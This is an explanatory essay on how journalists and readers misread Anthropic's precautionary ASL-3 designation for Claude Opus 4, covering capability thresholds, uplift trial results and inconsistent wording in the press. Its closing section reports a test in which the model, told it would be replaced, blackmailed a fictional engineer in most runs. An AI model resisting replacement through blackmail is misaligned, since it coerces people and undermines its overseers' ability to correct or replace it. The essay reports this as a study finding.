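# How the press and the public misread precautionary AI capability designations

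## What a precautionary designation says and how it can be misread

A precautionary designation is a developer's decision to treat an AI model as if it had a dangerous capability because the developer cannot rule the capability out. Anthropic made such a decision on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. The concern was that the model could help with weapons, especially biological ones. In its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the capability level at which its policy requires those protections. Because it could not "clearly rule out" the risk, it called the measures precautionary and provisional. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the ordinary protections.

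Other developers reasoned the same way. Two months later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, activated extra safeguards for a new product without "definitive evidence" of the danger (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). The *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research with advisers from 30 countries, describes these decisions as the developers did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, called the new safeguards precautionary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several major developers added safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that their models could help novices make weapons. But much of the public argument treated the decisions either as proof that the models could help make weapons or as advertising.

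### The terms

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance and that requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The one that mattered for Opus 4 is CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, make or deploy such weapons.

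Anthropic's definition considers an attacker with funding, up to a year of time and no special expertise. It compares what that attacker could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic concedes in footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure exactly where to draw the line. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws a similar line, called High capability, but compares against the tools of 2021. A model that had plainly crossed either line would therefore help a novice significantly more than older tools do. That is a serious finding, but it is far from showing that anyone with access to the model could build a weapon.

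A safeguards standard is the set of protections that a developer attaches to a threshold. Anthropic calls its sets AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, and it applied the ASL-3 Standard to Opus 4. Since October 2024, "ASL" has formally referred to the safeguards rather than the models, so "an ASL-3 model" is a loose expression. The standard covers both deployment and security. For deployment, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), separate language models check users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. The company also pays outsiders who report ways around the block. The security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

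Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes uplift studies as tests of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. In the trial that Anthropic ran before the release, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic expressed uplift as the ratio of the average scores. For example, if the internet group had averaged 20% and the group with the model 40% (invented figures), the uplift would have been 2. Anthropic called trials of this kind substantially weaker proxies for the real situation because a plan on paper leaves out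 laboratory skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

All of this appears in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and its release decision. The card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of its predecessor, as the blogger Willison (2025) noted. Few people outside the field will read it. Most will see only the label, perhaps with one sentence of explanation, so it matters how much they can learn from it.

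### Three states of evidence

Anthropic sorts its tests into two groups. Rule-out tests can show that a model is below a capability threshold, if it performs badly enough. Rule-in tests can show that a model has crossed the threshold, if it reliably succeeds at tasks that would indicate a dangerous ability. A model can do too well for a rule-out test but not well enough for a rule-in test, and then it is undetermined whether the model has the capability.

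One test for Opus 4 gave the model long virology tasks, with two thresholds that Anthropic set beforehand. A score below 50% would count towards ruling the capability out, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and anything in between would call for further evaluation. No single test is decisive, since Anthropic weighs several together, but the middle range shows that "undetermined" describes the developer's knowledge. The model either gives novices significant help or does not (leaving aside the fuzziness of the line), and in the middle range the developer cannot tell which.

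There are good reasons to expect models to spend a long time in that zone. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests typically need trials with human participants and are much harder to run. The company also designs its evaluations to give warning before a model has the dangerous ability. In a footnote to its policy, it anticipates a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as only a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

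Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic can keep a model under the ordinary ASL-2 Standard only if it makes an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the capability threshold. If Anthropic cannot make that case, it commits to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

| State of evidence | What the developer can show | Safeguards under Anthropic's 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
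| Ruled out | The model is far enough below CBRN-3 | ASL-2 Standard |
| Undetermined | Neither that the model is far enough below CBRN-3 nor that it has crossed | ASL-3 Standard |
| Established | The model has crossed CBRN-3 | ASL-3 Standard |

Someone who knows only that a model carries ASL-3 safeguards therefore cannot tell whether the developer has found a dangerous capability or has merely been unable to rule one out. The policy itself does not always distinguish the two. Anthropic's summary of the conditions for releasing a model lists two cases: the model is sufficiently far from the thresholds, or its capabilities "have surpassed" a threshold and the stricter safeguards are in place. The summary omits the case where Anthropic has not determined whether a model has passed a threshold, although Anthropic first put the policy to use with such a model.

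People got the distinction wrong in both directions. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the journalist's newsletter Obsolete, describes Opus 4 as "reaching ASL-3" and in the next sentence correctly reports that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the protections. Under a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one reader was slightly confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company was treating as if it had. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, a story in the trade publication TechRepublic, makes the opposite mistake by saying that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, when Anthropic had written that it did not know whether the model had.

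### What the label is worth: an invented example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that developers have placed ten models under precautionary designations, and that these models have, on average, a 30% chance of having crossed their thresholds. Ten other models have no designation, and their average chance is 2%.

About three of the ten designated models will then have crossed the threshold. Readers who take every designation as proof of the capability will be wrong about the other seven, while those who dismiss the label and assume that none of the ten has the capability will be wrong about three. Among the undesignated models the expected number is 0.2, so most likely none has crossed.

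The label is still informative. An expected 3.2 of the twenty models have crossed the threshold, so someone who picks one at random without seeing its label should put the chance that it has crossed at 16%. That chance rises to 30% if the model has a designation and falls to 2% if it doesn't. A designated model is therefore fifteen times as likely to have crossed as an undesignated one, even though anyone who treated the designation as proof would be wrong more often than right.

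A single later result cannot show whether a designation was justified. If further tests clear one of the ten models, that is the result to expect seven times out of ten. Judging a designation fairly requires looking at a series of cases or at the evidence the developer had at the time.

The whole dispute also depends on the 30% chance that a designated model is dangerous. Reading the designation as proof would be a harmless shortcut if that chance were 95%, and the designation would be uninformative if it were 2%, the same as for undesignated models. The label comes without a percentage, and the true figure depends partly on how cautious the developer is. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected does twenty times as much harm as protecting a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. Protecting the model then does less expected harm whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds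 1 in 21, or just under 5%. A developer that follows this rule will designate many models that later prove harmless, and will have been right to do so given what it knew. Reading a designation as proof is therefore most misleading when the developer is most cautious.

### Reading as proof and reading as marketing

Reading as proof means taking a precautionary designation to show that the model has the dangerous capability. News stories seldom assert this outright. More often, the headline drops a hedge that was in the document, as in Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), although the story's first sentence has "might raise". The mistake is avoidable. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted that OpenAI had chosen the High classification without definitive evidence of risk, and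 praised the choice as precaution. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo for the TIME story *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

Reading a designation as marketing means treating it as publicity with little or no evidence behind it. This confuses the claim that the developer gains from the warning with the claim that the warning is false, and each claim needs separate support.

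It is easy to believe that a company gains from warning about its model's power, because the warning also advertises that power and makes the company look responsible. Perrigo reported that Claude was bringing in over $2 billion in annualised revenue, in direct competition with ChatGPT, and that Anthropic itself judges whether it complies with its policy. But Anthropic also has reasons to avoid a designation. Stricter safeguards take computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and Kaplan spoke of not wanting to affect customers.

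But a motive does not make a statement untrue. A roof may leak even if the roofer who warns about it would earn money from the repair, and the way to find out is to inspect the roof.

A developer's motive does change how much weight the bare announcement deserves. If the developers in the invented example had designated all twenty models regardless of the test results, a designation would have left the chance at 16%, where it stood before. The weight therefore depends on whether the developer's tests could have led to a different decision. Anthropic's apparently could have, since the company ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4. The record on Opus 4 is more mixed. Anthropic wrote that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to protect its next, most advanced model pre-emptively, even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary, because it wanted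 to be ready and to start refining the safeguards. It also pointed to test results that had raised its concern. But outsiders can learn less about a model from a designation made partly for practice than from one based on the tests alone.

Calling a designation false also needs some care, because "we cannot rule this out" is a statement about the developer's evidence. The statement is false if the developer's tests did rule the capability out, and true but nearly worthless if the tests were too weak to rule anything out. A later trial finding that the model gives novices little help does not make it false. To show that a designation was a false alarm in the damaging sense, a critic must show that the developer knew better, or could easily have known better, when it made the decision.

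### What different kinds of evidence can show

The developers' own documents are the best evidence of what a company claimed and how firmly. They are weaker evidence that the claim was sound, especially since Anthropic withholds some of its weapons-related thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish. News stories show which words reached the public, but learning what people came to believe requires experiments in which researchers vary the wording of a warning or press release and then question the people who read it. Such experiments can isolate the effect of a phrase, though a result about one sort of warning may only partly apply to another. Critics' arguments can reveal a motive or a gap in the published reasoning, but cannot by themselves show that a model lacks a capability.

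The most direct evidence on that question comes from laboratory trials, in which novices attempt real procedures with and without a model's help. Even these results may not carry over to an actual attack. Anthropic was unsure how uplift in its own tests translates into real-world uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes substantial uncertainty about the overall risk, and some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures are still obstacles for novices. Tests by outsiders are the most direct way to check whether a developer has invented or exaggerated a danger, provided that the testers have enough access to the model and no stake in the result. Such tests are easier to arrange for hacking than for biology, because a tester can let a model attack a practice network, but nobody can safely do the equivalent with a pathogen.

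## What Anthropic's documents said about Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic explained its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in a web announcement, a report of about 25 pages on the new safeguards, and the system card. All three stated that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards. But they gave different reasons for applying them anyway, and they were inconsistent about whether Anthropic's policy required it to. The label "ASL-3" had also meant something different two years earlier.

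### The history of the term "ASL"

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. A biosafety level specifies precautions, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that "ASL" primarily did too. But it also considered it "colloquially useful" to apply the term to models. An "ASL-3 model" would be one whose capabilities required ASL-3 safety measures but not ASL-4 ones.

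The colloquial sense was at least as prominent in the policy itself. Anthropic attached the footnote to a sentence that defined ASL-2 as "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe", and it classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. It then defined an ASL-3 model by its capabilities, as one that would either substantially raise the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

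Under that definition, calling a model ASL-3 meant claiming that it had a dangerous capability. People who learned the term in 2023 had good reason to take it as proof of such a capability when they saw it again in 2025.

In version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic defined ASL Standards as "a set of technical and operational measures" for training and deploying models safely, and made capability thresholds a separate concept. Anthropic explained in the changelog that "ASL" now refers to "groups of technical and operational safeguards", whereas it "previously also referred to models". The aim was to match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". For example, under the version in force when Opus 4 came out, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would need ASL-3 security even if it could not help anyone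 make weapons.

The company defined the ASL-3 Standard in that version's glossary as the safeguards required "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". This definition fits Opus 4 because it does not depend on the model being dangerous.

In 2025, Anthropic did not consistently follow its new usage, in which ASL-3 means a set of safeguards. Its report on the safeguards described the security needed to protect "ASL-3 models", and its system card said Anthropic could not rule out "ASL-3 capabilities" and, elsewhere, "ASL-3 risks". Neither of the system card's phrases makes literal sense under the new usage. They are shorthand for capabilities or risks that call for ASL-3 safeguards, which is the colloquial usage of 2023. Kaplan was more careful in his TIME interview with Perrigo, where he talked about working "under the ASL-3 standard". The numbering also made confusion more likely,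 because the CBRN-3 threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards shared a digit. The journalist who described Opus 4 as "reaching ASL-3" was using the term much as Anthropic still did.

The levels lost their central place in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and moved its notes on them to an appendix. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic still uses the term for "present levels of risk mitigations", meaning the protections it maintains for existing models. For future capabilities, it prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". The old CBRN-3 threshold no longer has a number and now covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that reach it. In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic said that in May 2025 it had activated "ASL-3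 safeguards for relevant models", wording that applies the label to the safeguards, as the 2024 definition requires.

### What the tests found

Although CBRN-3 covered four kinds of weapons, almost all the published evidence about Opus 4 concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results. The table shows the biological tests relevant to the ASL-3 decision.

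| Test | Level of concern | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed level | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially more risk in parts of the process |
| Long virology tasks (two) | Under 50% counts towards ruling out, over 80% towards ruling in | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
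| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it | Above it |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Completing the whole task | Not reached | Not reached |
| General laboratory biology | Human level in all four parts | Not reached | Reached in three |

The uplift trial is the test closest to the definition of CBRN-3. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms and let them use any software they liked, but gave them no advice on how to use it. Plans by participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those with Sonnet 4 and 63% for those with Opus 4. Opus 4's uplift was therefore about 2.5 times, up from 1.53 times for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant's plan, including those made with Claude, contained what the company called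 critical failures.

The uplift of 2.53 is below 2.8, the level that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule the capability out. This was a reasonable judgement given how small the groups were. Anthropic gave ±13 points alongside the averages for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. If this figure describes the spread among individuals and each group had nine people, the standard error of the uplift is about 0.5. A range of one standard error either way then runs from about 2.1 to 3.0, which includes 2.8. If the ±13 instead describes the uncertainty of the averages, the range is much wider.

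But the trial could not have produced an uplift of 5 with any model, because the internet group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone in the other group would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more as a sign of significant added risk. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gap was 75. So by these measures the trial could clear a model or fail to clear it, but could not show that a model had crossed the threshold.

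Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity red-teamed both models for three days, questioning them to find weaknesses. They also tested versions without safeguards, and judged whether a release without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted a substantial increase for Opus 4, but only in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Both models still made errors that would have kept many attackers from succeeding. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

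The long virology tasks gave the most worrying result. Opus 4 scored 83% on one of them, above the level Anthropic had set for ruling the capability in. Both of its scores allowed for five attempts, so it would typically have scored lower with one. Anthropic wrote that the scores increased its level of concern, but did not describe the result as a rule-in. Anyone arguing that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold could have cited the 83% score, although one task out of two is weak evidence for a claim about whole weapons programmes.

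Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range on both tasks, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation, but the company ruled out a need for ASL-3 safeguards on other grounds. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, and the uplift was clearly lower, although the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic wrote in the system card only that Sonnet 4 remained below the thresholds of concern, but in its report on the safeguards it wrote that the model's improvements "did not approach" them. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a score of 63.5% on a test where 80% counts towards ruling in the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

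Other results gave less reason for concern. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the 33 weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. No model completed the task of evading DNA order screening. The virology questions with images were no longer informative, because even Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts.

Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter ASL-4 Standard. The ASL-4 threshold concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. In tests of more creative and computational biology, Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7. An expert who questioned the model for two days concluded that it was unlikely to help specialists to a seriously concerning degree.

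Opus 4 did best on the long tasks that most resemble an attacker's work and less well on specific knowledge. Anthropic summarized the results as "mixed performance" on dangerous knowledge and improved use of tools. They give a reason, unrelated to publicity, for treating the model differently from Sonnet 4, though they do not establish that it had crossed CBRN-3.

### Two explanations for the decision

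The decision began with the release of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had judged that model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ordinary safeguards. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, and the company warned that future models would soon be near or over the threshold. After that release, it decided to protect its next, most advanced model pre-emptively and began to prepare. Before releasing Opus 4, it paid outsiders to try to get past the ASL-3 filters while they were running on Sonnet 3.7.

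In the same section of the report, Anthropic also gave the test results as a reason for the decision, in addition to the plan it had made before the final tests. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks, and the company wrote in the report's abstract that this "meant that we could not rule out the need" for the ASL-3 Standard.

The other two documents each emphasise one of these explanations. In the announcement, under the heading "Rationale", Anthropic recalled its earlier warning and wrote that it had "proactively decided" to launch Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, but cited no test result. In the system card's account of the release decision, Anthropic described months of testing and internal review and wrote that it had decided "based on these assessments", without mentioning the plan.

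| | Announcement | Report | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic had not determined | Whether the model's capabilities "actually require" ASL-3 protections | Whether the ASL-3 Standard "is required for this model" | Whether the model "has definitively passed" the threshold |
| Main reason for the safeguards | The plan | The plan and the tests | The tests |
| How Anthropic described the step | Caution that the policy "allows" | "a precautionary measure" | "a precautionary, provisional action", but also "required" |

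The plan makes it easy to read the designation as marketing. Critics can suspect that Anthropic wanted to introduce the safeguards at a prominent launch and looked for a justification afterwards. Anthropic made this suspicion easier by writing in the announcement that its approach had let it develop and refine the protections "before we needed them". The phrase suggests that it did not need them yet, although Anthropic had just written that it did not know whether it did.

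Anthropic's documents all say that the company adds safeguards when it fails to show that a model is safe enough. This is the part a summary is most likely to leave out. Without it, someone who hears that a model did much better on weapons-related tests, and that the company then added safeguards against weapons, will naturally conclude that the tests showed the model was dangerous.

The explanations are compatible. Under the policy, the test results were enough on their own to justify the safeguards, and the plan explains why the safeguards were ready on release day. The documents do not establish whether Anthropic would have used them if the tests had cleared Opus 4. The report covers the case where the company "had not yet determined" that the protections were necessary, which is weaker than a promise to apply them whatever the tests showed. The treatment of Sonnet 4 does not settle this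 either, because the plan concerned only the most advanced model. It is therefore unclear how much the label alone revealed about Opus 4.

### Whether the safeguards were required

Anthropic was also unclear about whether its policy required higher safeguards for Opus 4 or only allowed them. In the announcement, it first explained that it must apply higher safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if it has not determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" one. The second condition applied to Opus 4, so by this rule the safeguards were required. Yet under the next heading, Anthropic wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and to use "a higher standard than we are sure is needed".

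The other documents show the same uncertainty about whether the safeguards were required. The report says Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 required the ASL-3 Standard. But the system card's chapter on evaluations opens with a box listing the safeguards required for each model, and the entry for Opus 4 is the ASL-3 Standard. The main text of the policy commits Anthropic to upgrading the safeguards whenever it cannot make the case for the lower standard, while a footnote about the same situation says Anthropic would "choose to implement" them.

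The duty may not yet have arisen when Anthropic released Opus 4, because the policy ties it to the end of comprehensive testing and the company was still evaluating the model. But Anthropic had to release the model under one standard or the other, and using the lower one required an affirmative case that the company could not make.

It is more plausible that Anthropic used "required" and "needed" in two senses. Safeguards can be needed because a model is dangerous, or because a policy requires them while nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. Opus 4 fell into the second category. On this reading, the announcement's two apparently conflicting statements are both roughly true, except for the word "allows". Anthropic also acted as if it were under an obligation. It carried out the follow-up ASL-4 assessment that its policy prescribes for any model under ASL-3 safeguards, and it described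 that assessment as required.

Anthropic promised in the policy to notify the US government if a model "requires stronger protections" than ASL-2. This promise applied to Opus 4 only if the policy required such protections for it, not if Anthropic adopted them voluntarily.

The wording also affects what the public concludes. Describing the safeguards as voluntary caution makes the company look responsible, which people who suspect marketing already think is its goal. If the safeguards are described as required, with no explanation that uncertainty alone is enough to require them, the wording suggests that the model failed a safety test. A more accurate summary would have been that Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 safeguards for any model it cannot show to be safe enough without them, and that Opus 4 was the first such model.

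Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a fourth document, contains the clearest warning against reading the decision as proof. The company wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established". This covers AI in general, so it goes further than anything the company wrote about Opus 4 alone. But the document is a redacted technical report on filters and ways around them, and few people looking for a description of the model's abilities would open it.

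### Kaplan's two statements

Kaplan gave the most widely accessible explanation of the decision in his interview with Perrigo. He said "you could try to synthesize something like COVID" or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling "suggests that this might be possible". He said the company was "not claiming affirmatively" to know the model was risky, but that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

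These statements are consistent, because saying that something might be possible leaves open that it is not. A developer that cannot rule out a danger can truthfully say both. But the remark about COVID suggests more than the disclaimer does. It names a disease everyone knows and cites the company's modelling, so it sounds like a finding despite the hedge. The disclaimer is about the limits of Anthropic's knowledge and gives the listener nothing to picture.

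The only evidence in Kaplan's remark is the modelling. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its best estimates of how uplift in its tests translates into real attacks relied on "a probabilistic model". If this is what Kaplan meant, his claim was an extrapolation from tests in which nobody tried to make a virus. The experts Anthropic surveyed also disagreed about how much a lack of practical skills learned only in a laboratory would hold a novice back.

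Kaplan also told Perrigo that Opus 4 had shown "significantly greater" performance in the uplift trials than Google search or earlier models. That fairly describes an average score of 63% against 25%. But the definition of CBRN-3 also contains the word "significantly", so the remark can sound like an admission that the model had crossed the threshold. Kaplan was only comparing scores for written plans, and the difference was narrowly within the acceptable range by the measure Anthropic had chosen for the trial.

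Kaplan was more precise when he described the risk that the company could not exclude, which was that the model might help a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. Kaplan specified the kind of attacker, compared what that attacker could do with and without the model, and made clear that the company was unsure. His description is close to the definition of CBRN-3, yet almost as vivid as the remark about COVID. If he had explained the COVID remark in the same way, it would have been much harder to quote as proof.

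## How news stories reported the Claude Opus 4 decision

Journalists usually explained that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the new ASL-3 safeguards if their story was about the safeguards, but mostly left this out if it was about the model's strange behaviour in tests. Of twelve stories published after the release, five had the safeguards in the headline or opening line, and all five included the caveat. The other seven mentioned ASL-3 only in passing and led with the model itself, most often with a test in which it tried to blackmail an engineer. Only two of those seven included the caveat, and one of the two garbled it.

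### Stories about the safeguards

CNBC, the business broadcaster, published one of the most accurate short accounts, and the local Texas station NBC DFW also ran it. CNBC reported, both in the third paragraph and in a summary above the story, that Anthropic was acting as a precaution and had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark that would require the protection. It applied "Level 3" to the controls rather than the model, and added that Sonnet 4 did not need them. All this took four or five sentences, so even a short story has room for the caveat.

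Readers of the CNBC story could still have concluded that Anthropic had to use the controls only if the model crossed a threshold. The company's policy also required them if Anthropic could not show that the model was safe enough. CNBC is hardly to blame for this omission, because Anthropic's own announcement had described using the controls as something the policy allows.

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse* is mostly about coding features and benchmark scores and discusses ASL-3 only near the end, but it does call the step precautionary. It closes by noting that it was unclear whether Opus 4 strictly required ASL-3, and that activating the safeguards early let Anthropic test and refine them. It slightly overstates the test results by giving the model's "advanced knowledge of CBRN risks" as the reason for the precaution, when Anthropic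 had described the model's performance on dangerous knowledge as mixed.

Some writers kept the caveat but worded it in a way that made the model sound safer. The second paragraph of RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* says that Opus 4 "has not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls". Like TechRepublic's "hasn't technically passed", that sounds as if the model did well in its tests. RTTNews also called ASL-3 Anthropic's "highest-tier" protocol. It was the strictest that Anthropic had ever used, but the policy had a stricter one, ASL-4, which the company had ruled out for Opus 4. Leaving out the caveat encourages people to read the decision as proof, but careless wording can also mislead them. Someone who hears that a company applied its highest level of protection to a model with no demonstrated need for it may well suspect that the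 decision was marketing.

### The order of the TIME story

Perrigo's exclusive for TIME gave more detail about the decision than any of the other eleven stories, and several writers borrowed from it. It opens with Kaplan saying that the newest AI models might be able to help would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic. In the fourth paragraph, Perrigo adds that Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models, then gives Kaplan's remark about COVID. The fifth begins with "Accordingly" and describes the stricter safeguards. Perrigo does not mention until the sixth that Anthropic was not certain of the risk and had not ruled it out. Kaplan's disclaimer follows in the seventh, and in the eighth Perrigo explains that Anthropic could return to the ASL-2 Standard if further tests showed that the model did not need the stricter one.

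The opening contains no false statements, since it includes a "might" and names the person making the claim, but the order of its points is a problem. Anyone who stopped after five paragraphs had read about worrying test results, then "accordingly", then the safeguards, and would reasonably infer that the tests had established the danger. Perrigo's wording of the caveat is also weak. He wrote that Anthropic was "not entirely certain", which suggests that the company was almost sure, whereas Anthropic had said that it had not determined the matter. Readers who reached the eighth paragraph, however, got a fuller explanation than in Anthropic's own announcement, which cited no test results.

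Some people read the TIME story before Anthropic made its announcement. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that TIME published the story early on 22 May, took it down and restored it at about the time of the launch, apparently after a mix-up over time zones. Anthropic's announcement appeared shortly before the story went back up. Anyone who read the early version had only Kaplan's remarks and Perrigo's framing to rely on.

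### "Level 3" on a "four-point scale"

Axios gave the decision two bullet points in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*. It first reported that Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that it was "classifying it as a Level 3" on its four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" It then reported that Anthropic had added safety measures "as a result". Axios did not mention that Anthropic had yet to determine whether Opus 4 required Level 3 protections.

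Axios reported a decision about safeguards as a finding about the model. In its account, Anthropic established that the model was riskier and then added safeguards. Further down, Axios presented the capability as a fact, explaining that the ranking was largely about "the model's capability to enable renegade production of nuclear and biological weapons".

The only threshold in the story is a different one, for models powerful enough to threaten humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said testing would no longer be enough for such models, and said "They're not at that threshold yet". A hurried reader could take this as a statement about weapons and conclude that Anthropic had both classified the model as dangerous and denied that it was.

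Anthropic had talked about classifying models before Axios did. It used the verb for Claude 2 in 2023, when an ASL could still describe a model, and formally gave up that usage only seven months before Opus 4 came out. The two phrases that Axios attached to the label are harder to trace.

The phrase "four-point scale" appears neither in Anthropic's announcement of the safeguards nor in the text of the 2023 web post that introduced the levels. It probably comes from counting the four entries listed in that post: ASL-1, ASL-2, ASL-3, and a joint entry for "ASL-4 and higher (ASL-5+)". The plus sign is there because Anthropic meant to add levels as models improved. The table in the policy itself has five rows, and the last contains only an ellipsis. "Level 3 on a four-point scale" suggests a model one step from the top, but Anthropic's scale had no top level. By May 2025 the levels were also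 formally sets of safeguards, so there was no longer an official scale of models.

Axios put "significantly higher risk" in quotation marks but named no source. The phrase is not in the announcement or the text of the 2023 post. The closest match is in the 2023 policy, where Anthropic wrote that information from an ASL-2 model was too unreliable to present "a significantly elevated risk of actual harm". Axios may have taken the words from Anthropic's overview picture of the levels in the 2023 post, so it is unclear whether Anthropic wrote them.

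Not every quotation in this coverage was exact, so the quotation marks alone do not settle what was said. CNBC quoted Kaplan as saying that on complex tasks there is more risk of the model going "off the rails". RTTNews quoted what looks like the same remark, but in its version the model "may behave unpredictably".

Even if "significantly higher risk" is Anthropic's own phrase, it most likely described the ASL-3 category of 2023, which was for models that had a dangerous capability. Quoting it in 2025 made a precautionary designation sound like a finding that the model had such a capability.

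Both phrases soon appeared together in The Stack, a technology site, which wrote that Anthropic had classified its new models as "Level 3" on a four-point scale for "significantly higher risk". It applied this to both models, although Sonnet 4 had stayed under the ASL-2 Standard. The writer had clearly drawn on the system card, since the story quotes both the worrying and the reassuring findings of the expert red-teamers. The writer also concludes that the risks remain low and adds an aside about the marketing value of such warnings. Even so, the story's description of the designation matches the one in Axios.

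The American Bazaar followed Axios more closely. Its sentence introducing the two models is nearly identical to the one in Axios, except that it gives the launch day as Tuesday instead of Thursday. The article also changed "a Level 3" to "a level three risk" and introduced the claim with "According to the company", which attributed a journalist's paraphrase to Anthropic.

The next paragraph in The American Bazaar drew on the TIME interview. Perrigo had reported that, in tests, Opus 4 did better than earlier models at advising novices. The American Bazaar wrote that Opus 4 was "more likely than previous models to be able to advise novices", then printed Kaplan's disclaimer in full. Within a few lines, readers learned that Anthropic had classified the model as a level three risk and that it did not claim to know the model was risky. Both statements can be true only if "level three" refers to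 a precaution, which the site had not explained.

### The confusion with the blackmail test

Anthropic also tested what Opus 4 would do when it learned that it was about to be replaced. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and was given emails showing that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The test left it two real options, to accept its replacement or to use blackmail. *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), published in the magazine Entrepreneur, reported that the model chose blackmail 84% of the time.

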